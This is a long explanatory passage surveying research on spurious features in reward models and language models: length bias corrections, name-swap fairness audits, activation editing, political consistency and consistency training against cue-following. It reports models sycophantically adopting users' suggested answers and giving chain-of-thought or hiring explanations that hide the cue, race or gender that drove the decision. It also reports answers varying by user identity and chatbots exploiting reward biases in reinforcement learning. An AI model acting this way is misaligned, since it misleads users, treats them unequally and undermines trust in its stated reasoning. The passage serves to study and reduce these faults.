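Neither version of the penalty fully accounts for the fact that length can be a sign of quality. If thorough replies are better, and are longer because they are thorough, then a reward based only on thoroughness would be higher on average for long replies, and the unconditional penalty would discourage that reward. The conditional penalty allows chosen replies to be both longer and better rewarded than rejected ones, so it can preserve more of the useful link between length and quality. But if people chose some replies merely for being long, it can preserve that bias too.

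The bins also mix replies to different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of this mixing in a different length correction. On a set of general instructions, that correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer models now gave higher rewards to shorter replies.

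### Edited answers and ties

The MMD penalty requires the trainer to name each unwanted feature in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies the qualities that should matter. Its method, Crome, is a form of counterfactual data augmentation. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five relevant qualities for each question, then rewrites answers to change one quality at a time, worsening answers that people chose and improving answers they rejected.

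One question asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer says of greenhouse gases, "These gases trap heat in the atmosphere, causing the planet to warm." The version made less accurate says instead that they "make the sky brighter." The reward model learns to score the original higher.

Such edits can also change irrelevant features, since a more accurate answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds pairs labeled as ties. It takes two answers to one question and presents them as answers to an unrelated one. For example, both answers about global warming might appear under a question about boiling eggs. Neither is any use there, so neither should get a higher reward, whatever their length or layout. The full loss is

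loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − (λ/2) × Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the edited pairs. The second covers the ties and is smallest when d, the difference between the two rewards, is zero. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

Crome handles length by treating completeness and conciseness as separate qualities. In the global warming example, it makes the rejected answer more complete by adding an explanation of how the gases cause warming, and labels the new version as better. It makes the chosen answer less concise by adding remarks such as "So basically, global warming has many causes," and labels that version as worse. Both edits add words, so length alone cannot predict the labels. However, this approach depends on the language model's judgment, and for this question the model listed omitting essential details as a way to increase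 conciseness.

The ties also have a limitation. A reward model could learn from them that length and layout don't matter when both answers are irrelevant, yet still favor length among relevant answers. As Srivastava and colleagues describe it, the lesson is that bullet points deserve a reward only if the content is relevant. Even so, every variant of Crome that included some kind of tie outperformed the variant with edited answers alone.

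RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two replies. With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, accuracy was 79.1% for an ordinary reward model, 83.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% for Crome. For models that read both replies together and pick one, accuracy was 81.2%, 82.5% and 87.8%, respectively. Much of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety.

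Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench to test changes they had not used in training. This benchmark alters RewardBench's prompts and replies with paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant code and other changes that are meant not to affect which reply is better. The version that scores replies separately reached 69.8%, compared with 65.7% for RRM and 61.5% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence of robustness to unfamiliar features, but the benchmark does not isolate length or flattery.

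In Crome's downstream test, Gemma 2 9B wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt and a reward model picked one. When the reward models chose among 32 replies, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's pick in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Choosing among existing replies can improve what the user sees, but the test did not involve training a chatbot with Crome, so it doesn't show what a chatbot would learn to exploit during reinforcement learning.

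### Splitting the internal representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method designed to separate relevant from irrelevant features without requiring anyone to specify them. An ordinary reward model computes the reward from the final layer's activations at the last token. CausalRM first converts these activations, h, into two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" list, z^c, with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list, z^nc, with 512. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in z^c alone.

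This restriction would accomplish little by itself, because the network could put everything into z^c. Yang and colleagues therefore train with several terms:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L_KL^c + λ₂L_KL^nc + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv

L_pref is the usual comparison loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry by penalizing its divergence from a fixed distribution. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, which encourages the other part to keep the information that z^c loses.

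The last term involves L_adv, the error of an *adversary*, a small model that predicts from z^nc which reply people chose. The adversary learns to reduce this error, but gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the rest of the network. The rest of the network therefore learns to remove from z^nc the information the adversary uses to make its prediction.

The adversary keeps information about people's choices out of z^nc, but it does not keep length out of z^c. If length predicts the choices in the training data, L_pref trains the network to put length in z^c, and the adversary trains it to remove length from z^nc. Only the limit on information in z^c counteracts this. CausalRM can therefore keep the part of length that reflects quality, but the loss cannot directly distinguish that part from a bias in people's choices. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant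 features can be recovered if, among other conditions, z^c has the same distribution in environments where the irrelevant features differ, but the loss contains no term that compares environments.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in their tests. For length, they grouped the preferred solutions to math problems by length and measured the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty applied to length, and 0.13 for CausalRM without the adversary. The adversary therefore seems to help, even though the loss does not guarantee it.

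To test CausalRM on sycophancy, researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. An ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data. CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, a loss of 1.7 points. The MMD penalty reached 67.1%, with the advantage of being given information about the phrase. CausalRM also lost little accuracy on four other dialogue datasets. But the phrase was the same in training and testing, and it neither flatters the user nor endorses a false belief.

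A reward model could pass both tests by becoming insensitive to everything, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed only the final answer in math solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the reward 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one gave similar results.

Chatbots trained with CausalRM improved too. On two math benchmarks similar to the training data, average accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model, and on five others it was 89.6%, compared with 83.1%. In dialogue, a judge model preferred the CausalRM chatbot's replies 54.8% of the time and the other chatbot's 12.1% of the time. These tests measure general quality, so they do not show whether the chatbot became less wordy or less flattering.

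### Biases that move elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, deducting reward for each token in its replies. With the largest deduction, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the deduction caused neither the overconfidence nor the loss of accuracy.

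A likely reason is that caveats add words, so the deduction lowers the scores of answers that include them. Reward models already tend to score direct answers higher. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal conflict. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore favor flattery, although their length experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

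Tests on a fixed set of replies can miss such shifts, because reinforcement learning leads the chatbot to write replies unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set can always tell whether a bias was removed or moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every reply is known. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot, or to select among its replies, and then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy together with accuracy. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough of these measurements to rule out a shift.

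## Decisions that change with a person's name or identity

Economists measured the effect of names on hiring long before language models screened applicants. In a *résumé audit*, researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Half had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively African-American names, such as Jamal Jones. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15. Names can also suggest social class, but callback rates for particular names bore little relation to the typical education of mothers who chose them.

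A larger audit by Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, covered 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost responses, so the average is a poor guide to how most of the companies behaved.

A language model is easier to audit than an employer in one respect, because a researcher can show it the same résumé under two different names and compare the decisions directly. An employer who received both copies would notice the duplication.

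### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if

P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every group a′. A is the protected attribute, such as race, and X is everything else on record about the person. U stands for background factors that nothing on record causes. Ŷ_{A←a′} is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. To work it out, an analyst infers U from the person's record, changes A while holding U fixed, and traces the consequences through a causal model. The requirement is counterfactual invariance applied to a person's group.

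A name swap tests much less than the full counterfactual, because it leaves alone the schooling and jobs that race may have influenced. The full counterfactual can also be ambiguous. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine a Black defendant, Bob, whom a court is assessing for his risk of reoffending. A White Bob might have had White parents or only White grandparents, and might have grown up in the same neighborhood or a different one. Anthis and Veitch leave open which comparison is right. A name-swap audit tests only whether the same document would have led to a different decision with another name at the top.

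Other definitions of fairness compare groups and need no causal model. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of favorable decisions in each group. *Equalized odds* requires the same rate among people with the same true outcome, so error rates are equal across groups. Which of these a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies depends on how the data arose, as with the independence conditions for text classifiers. Suppose people of two races commit crimes equally often, but the police catch more offenders of one race. Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity. If race and the outcome instead both affect who enters the dataset, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. Both results assume that the link between race and the outcome is purely spurious and that no causal effects cancel out.

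Demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, as the example of Anna and Omar showed. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that one often cannot tell from data alone whether a predictor with equal rates across groups is counterfactually fair, because one cannot observe what a person's results would have been as a member of the other group.

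Equal error rates have a different weakness, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with arrests. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. A predictor with equal error rates against arrest records will carry that difference into its predictions.

### Why deleting the name is not enough

Hiding an attribute such as race from a model can make its decisions less fair, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example from car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. If the insurer knows each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the preference that race explains and use what remains as an indicator of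 aggressiveness. In a simple linear model, this makes the price counterfactually fair.

Résumés contain many clues to a candidate's identity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other respects, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

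### Instructions that stopped working

In their main experiments, Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, varied the name and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each person. They tested three commercial models from 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. With little else in the prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

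The researchers then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in the commercial models, and Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and about 15 for a single instruction. All the gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the reverse of the racial gap in the résumé audits. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

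This may be partly because the simple test left little room for a gap. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in that test, so not many were borderline. With the company details, the models accepted between 40% and 83%.

Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations gave no sign of the gap. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race and gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Both times it noted the candidate's long experience, military background and dated formatting, but it called Williams's skills transferable and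 doubted that Baker was in the top tier.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations, much as Fein and colleagues did to reduce length bias in reward models. Activations are lists of numbers that can be treated as points in space, and a concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks found these directions by running each model on short synthetic scenarios about people of different races and genders. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations and divided each number by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable numbers would not have an outsized effect on the result. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u.

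Multiplying an activation list v by u, number by number, and adding up the products gives its position along the direction, written ⟨v, u⟩. The edit moves this position to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose activations average 3 along the direction u for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint b is 2. The correction moves activations at 2.7 and 1.2 to 2 and leaves their components perpendicular to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied this correction for race and gender together, at every token and every layer. Setting the position along u to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, probably because zero can be far from the values later layers normally receive.

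The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all. It also reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, even though the scenarios used to find the directions signaled race in other ways. This is the best evidence that the models had been responding to race in the college test and that the edit did more than suppress a reaction to particular names.

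After the edit, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. With the company details, the smaller Gemma 3's acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot explain a rise of 13.5 points. Raising one of two equally large groups to the other's acceptance rate increases the average by half the gap, which is 6 points even for a gap of 12, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient toward everyone.

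Editing a model's activations leaves its weights unchanged. The operator adds a small calculation to each layer whenever the model runs, and removing it restores the original model. Editing needs no examples of good hiring decisions. In training, an optimizer changes the weights to produce a specified behavior, and the model then runs without extra calculations. With editing, researchers choose the internal change and must then test how it affects behavior. They also need access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try editing on the commercial models. Moving activations along one direction may also leave other traces of race.

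In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) identified the neurons whose activity changed most when a prompt named a different group, then set them to zero in models of up to 3 billion parameters. This barely reduced the models' general abilities, but it could raise or lower their bias. The score used to choose neurons measured only how strongly each one reacted, so it selected neurons that worked against a stereotype along with those that promoted it.

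### Answers that depend on who is asking

Hiring tests examine how a model treats job applicants, but a chatbot may also treat its own users differently depending on who they are. Those users will rarely see what it would have told somebody else. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user profiles before factual questions. Models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users described as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States.

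A model's answers can change with a user's identity even when the user doesn't state it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) uses 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people with known demographic details. The researchers added the same new question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B across demographic groups. The questions covered symptoms, legal rights, benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on the user's identity.

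In some of these areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a government benefit. They were also less likely to advise older users to see a doctor than younger users with the same symptoms. The average differences in recommended salary were small, at most a little over $400.

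This design is more realistic than adding "I am a woman" to a prompt, but it isolates the cause less well. People from different groups may have discussed different subjects, and some may have stated their identity outright, so the comparison does not show that writing style alone changed the answers. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which makes differences easier to find. At their significance threshold, about 5% of questions would show a difference by chance.

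A model's answers can vary with the user's identity in ways that counting refusals or wrong answers would miss. When *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Qwen3-Max opened with facts about enforcement for one set of users (average age 39) and with geography for another (average age 21). In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused anyone career advice, but the warmth of the advice varied with the user's identity.

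### Training on replies to matched people

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's decisions change with a person's race or gender. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person. They then trained it with a standard reward model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. The model's replies improved overall, but its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between these groups than before.

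The reward model was part of the cause. It gave identical replies a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. A uniform bonus would do no harm, because the training method, GRPO, compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt. But when the reward model scores one style of reply higher for women and another higher for men, the chatbot learns to write differently for each.

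Demir and colleagues' most successful remedy scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. Let x be the prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with y and y′ the model's replies. The function τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. Training then adds pressure to reduce

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

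where r is the reward and E an average over replies. The first half asks whether replies written for the man, once reworded for the woman, would score as well as the replies she actually received. The second half does the reverse. Any bonus the reward model gives to one prompt cancels out. Equal averages do not guarantee equal advice, however, since two quite different replies can earn the same score.

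Three other language models judged the replies for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for needless remarks about identity. This method scored best, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored worst. A simpler method trained the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts. It did well on yes-or-no questions, but in longer replies the model still inserted phrases about the person's race or gender. The methods slowed the growth of bias during training but did not prevent it. Even a model trained to equalize average rewards ended with a far larger gap than it had at the start. The benchmarks covered new tasks, but only the races and genders used in training.

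### Political subjects

Political bias can also depend on the subject of a question, regardless of who asks it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but declined when asked to attack Islam and offered a narrower critique of particular doctrines and movements. Phan and colleagues assembled 50 such pairs of subjects, including Obama and Reagan, and had a judge model compare the framing of each pair of responses. They call the resulting score *sentiment consistency*.

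Their training method uses two kinds of prompt, because either kind alone would teach the model a shortcut. A model rewarded only for balance can hedge on everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can argue whatever side the user requests. For about 500 prompts, the reward was therefore

reward = balance × helpfulness

with balance highest for a response midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. An evasive answer earns little however balanced it is. For another 500 or so prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone.

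After this training, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, compared with 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model tested. *Helpfulness consistency* rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, but despite its name, this metric averages the helpfulness of all responses and doesn't compare the two sides. If the sides are equally large, an average of 95.1% allows a gap of at most about 10 points between them, while GPT-5.5's 76.3% could reflect equal treatment or a gap of 47 points.

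The effects extended beyond the training prompts. On a separate benchmark that pairs opposing political requests, the rate of even-handed treatment rose from 82% to 98%. Another test used the model's choices to infer how much it valued the lives of different people. Before training, the model valued the lives of every non-white group less than those of white people. Afterward, all the values were much closer to equal.

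What counts as balanced depends on the examples Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, and the midpoint between two political positions is not necessarily accurate or fair. Phan and colleagues also tested only single questions, so they did not examine whether a model becomes less helpful to a user whose politics emerge over a long conversation.

### Recognizing a group without judging by it

A model that could no longer tell which names are usually women's would be worse at translation and many other tasks, and MMLU scores would probably not show this loss. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, therefore tested recognition and stereotyping separately. They asked Gemma 2 9B to assign a race or gender to names, which usually have a right answer, and to professions, which don't. They measured bias by how far the model's answers about each profession were from an even split among groups.

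The researchers found features to remove using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They zeroed up to 100 features per layer, choosing either those that most influenced the model's answer or those whose activity correlated most strongly with a demographic group. Removing the features that most influenced the model's answers about the gender of names reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1% and slightly raised accuracy on names. Removing the equivalent features for race reduced bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%.

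The two abilities are therefore at least partly separable in this model, although most of the bias remained. The averages also hide differences between professions, with racial bias falling for developers and engineers but rising for janitors and carpenters. On a third task, assigning levels of education to professions, removing the most influential features increased bias by 75.5% because the model began answering "Bachelor's" for almost everything. Removing the most correlated features reduced bias by 30.7%. These tasks also test word association, which is quite different from deciding whom to interview.

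A user's identity should sometimes change the model's answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) includes the request "What are some books or movies that represent people from my background?", and giving everyone the same reply would be useless. *Safer for Whom?* pairs questions from an eating disorder forum with profiles that vary the user's vulnerability, weight, gender and race. A user's history of anorexia is a good reason to answer a question about fasting differently, but their race usually isn't.

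Researchers have proposed several narrower requirements. For factual questions, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) treats a demographic detail as relevant if removing it would change the facts, rules or constraints needed to find the correct answer. Its method hides all other demographic details before the model answers. For open-ended replies, Demir and colleagues require only that the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone be about equally likely under both prompts, so names and pronouns may differ. For decisions about people, Kusner and colleagues mention *path-specific* versions of counterfactual fairness, which let an attribute affect the outcome through some routes but not others. For example, an employer might let a candidate's national origin affect a hiring decision through their fluency in a language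 the job requires, but not through their name.

Demir and colleagues sorted their roughly 2,500 pairs by whether the two people should get the same response, should get different responses, or either was acceptable. When they trained on a mixture and applied their remedies only to pairs that called for the same response, the quality of replies that needed demographic information did not decline. They acknowledge that the sorting rests on contestable judgments, and they decided not to release the scoring rubrics to avoid presenting those judgments as ground truth.

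## Chatbots that follow the user's suggested answer

It is easier to train a model to ignore a user's guess than a film's genre or a person's race, because a trainer can always write the same question with and without the guess. Models also tend to answer better without a wrong guess, so a model's own answer to the prompt without the guess can serve as the training target for the prompt with it.

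*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) turned this idea into a method called *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). BCT is a form of *consistency training*, which trains a model to behave the same way on related prompts.

### One question, step by step

One of their examples is a question about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. Without a cue, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, and it chose option A. With a cue for option B, it argued that the oil can break down and add nutrients, and it chose B. Training on this question has three steps:

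1. Give the model the clean prompt, ask it to reason step by step, and save its response.
2. Pick one of the options at random and add a cue for it to the prompt, such as "I think it's B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response, including the reasoning, to the cued prompt.

If x̃ is the cued prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the saved response, the loss is

loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x̃, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

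where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the cued prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is low when the saved response is likely despite the cue.

Step 2 picks the option at random, so the cue sometimes points to the right answer. If it always pointed to a wrong one, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be independent of the suggestion.

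The saved response includes the reasoning because cues distort that too, usually without being mentioned. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue. For most kinds of cue, none of the responses mentioned it, and for every kind, at most 14% did. On MMLU questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses followed a cue and gave an internally consistent argument for the chosen answer, though the argument's premises could be false. After BCT, the figure was 15.1%. A person grading such arguments might well approve them, which is a reason to prefer a method that requires no grading.

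### Cues left out of training

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 prompts with saved responses, half of which included reasoning and half of which gave only an answer. Every cue was a suggestion from the user, but its position in the prompt varied, as did its wording, which came from 64 versions written by GPT-4. The researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

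Fine-tuning a model on its own answers might change its behavior even if the prompts contain no cues. The control was therefore a second copy of the model, trained on its own answers to clean prompts, with the same amount of text.

They then tested both copies on questions from other datasets with nine kinds of cue. Eight were *held-out cues*, meaning kinds that had not appeared in training. Most figures in the table show how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of choosing a particular wrong answer. The figures for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options show the percentage of answers that changed.

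| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The model must explain a wrong answer placed in its own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An example in the prompt gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
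| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| In the examples, a bet was wise whenever it paid off | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The two options appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

On the trained cue, the effect fell from 23 points to 3, while in the control it fell to 16. Across the eight held-out cues, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27, while in the control it fell to 38. Further training on the model's own answers therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point improvement on the held-out cues, and pairing those answers with cues accounts for the rest.

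A held-out cue's similarity to the trained cue did not predict the improvement. The effect of the black squares fell by more than half, even though they are a pattern for the model to notice rather than an opinion. The effect of a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn fell by only a quarter, even though that cue, like the trained one, states an answer outright.

BCT did little to stop models from copying faulty arguments. Chua and colleagues suggest that most cues draw the model toward a particular option, whereas a faulty argument also gives it wrong steps to copy. Training a model to disregard an opinion may not teach it to check reasoning.

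The training had no measurable effect on the model's sensitivity to the order of the options. To test this, the researchers had the model judge which of two responses was better and counted how often its preference changed when they swapped the two. Chua and colleagues point out that the prompt contains no added text for the model to ignore. There is also no clean prompt to train on, because the options must appear in some order. A judge that chose at random would change its preference half the time, so a figure near 50% could reflect either guessing or a preference for one position.

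Training with a single wording of the suggestion worked less well than training with varied wordings. It reduced the average effect of held-out cues by 20%, compared with 37% for the varied wordings and 12% for the control. Text classifiers had a similar problem when edits were too much alike.

Even with varied wordings, BCT did not make the model less sensitive to how the question was phrased. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each question, and the researchers measured how much the model's answers varied across them using entropy, which is 0 bits when all ten answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two options. Average entropy rose from 1.01 bits before training to 1.10 bits after, for both BCT and the control. The more capable GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower figure was possible.

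Most side effects were small. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's fell slightly further, to 61.1%. A test of instruction following showed no decline. However, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model had apparently learned to ignore some of what users said even when the task depended on it.

### Newer models and stale answers

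Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Gemma models and on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step thinking turned off. They tested the models on new questions, but only with the kind of cue used in training, a wrong answer suggested by the user. BCT made the Gemma models avoid the suggested answer more often, by 9.6 to 12.8 percentage points, without lowering their accuracy on clean MMLU questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from avoiding the suggested answer 86.0% of the time to 89.2%, but its accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%.

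Those figures include mistakes that the cue did not cause. If Gemini's errors on clean questions were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one about 3% of the time anyway. The suggestion would then account for about 11 of the original 14 points and about 7 of the 11 that remained after training. By this estimate, training reduced the suggestion's effect by roughly a third, far less than the 86% that Chua and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

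A trainer could instead collect good answers once and reuse them for later models. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways in which such answers become stale:

- *Specification staleness* arises when a developer changes its guidelines for how the model should respond. The old answers then train new models to follow the old guidelines.
- *Capability staleness* arises when the answers come from a weaker model. A stronger model that learns to imitate them may become less capable.

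BCT avoids both kinds of staleness by generating new answers from the model being trained. This prevents specification staleness by design, provided that the model already follows the new guidelines on clean prompts. The effect of capability staleness has to be tested by experiment. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

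That is an extreme case, because the two models differ greatly in ability. The same outdated answers did not reduce Gemma 2 27B's accuracy. In experiments on harmful requests, answers from the previous generation of models were sometimes better than fresh ones and sometimes worse. Slightly outdated answers may therefore do little harm.

Irpan and colleagues also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the cued prompt as the other. This worked better than BCT on the smallest Gemma model, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it lowered the rate of avoiding wrong suggestions from 86.0% to 73.0%.

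### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT trains the model on responses that it wrote without seeing the cue. When the model later answers a real user, it may write a remark such as "the user is confident that it's C" and then have to continue from there. The training responses contain no such remarks, so the model gets no practice in recovering from one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the procedure so that the model learns from its own attempts at the cued prompt. "On-policy" means that the training responses come from the model as it currently is. The researchers start with two identical copies of a model and train only one of them, the *student*. At each step:

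1. The student reads the cued prompt x̃ and writes a response.
2. The frozen copy reads the clean prompt x, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response.
3. Training makes a token less likely if the student gave it a higher probability than the frozen copy did, and more likely if the student gave it a lower one.

The comparison for token y_t is

δ_t = log π_student(y_t | x̃, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log π_frozen(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

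Suppose the prompt includes "THE ANSWER IS C", and the student gives C a probability of 0.8 as its final answer. If the frozen copy, whose prompt omits that sentence, gives C a probability of 0.1, then δ is log 8, or about 2.1, and training pushes the student away from C. The average of δ over the student's responses measures how far the student's behavior on the cued prompt is from the original model's behavior on the clean one.

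Han and colleagues compared this method with BCT on three open models that reason before answering. They trained the models on 14,222 pairs and tested them on 6,000 pairs with different questions and mostly new wordings. The table shows how many percentage points a wrong suggestion added to the rate at which the models chose the suggested option.

| Model | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
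| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

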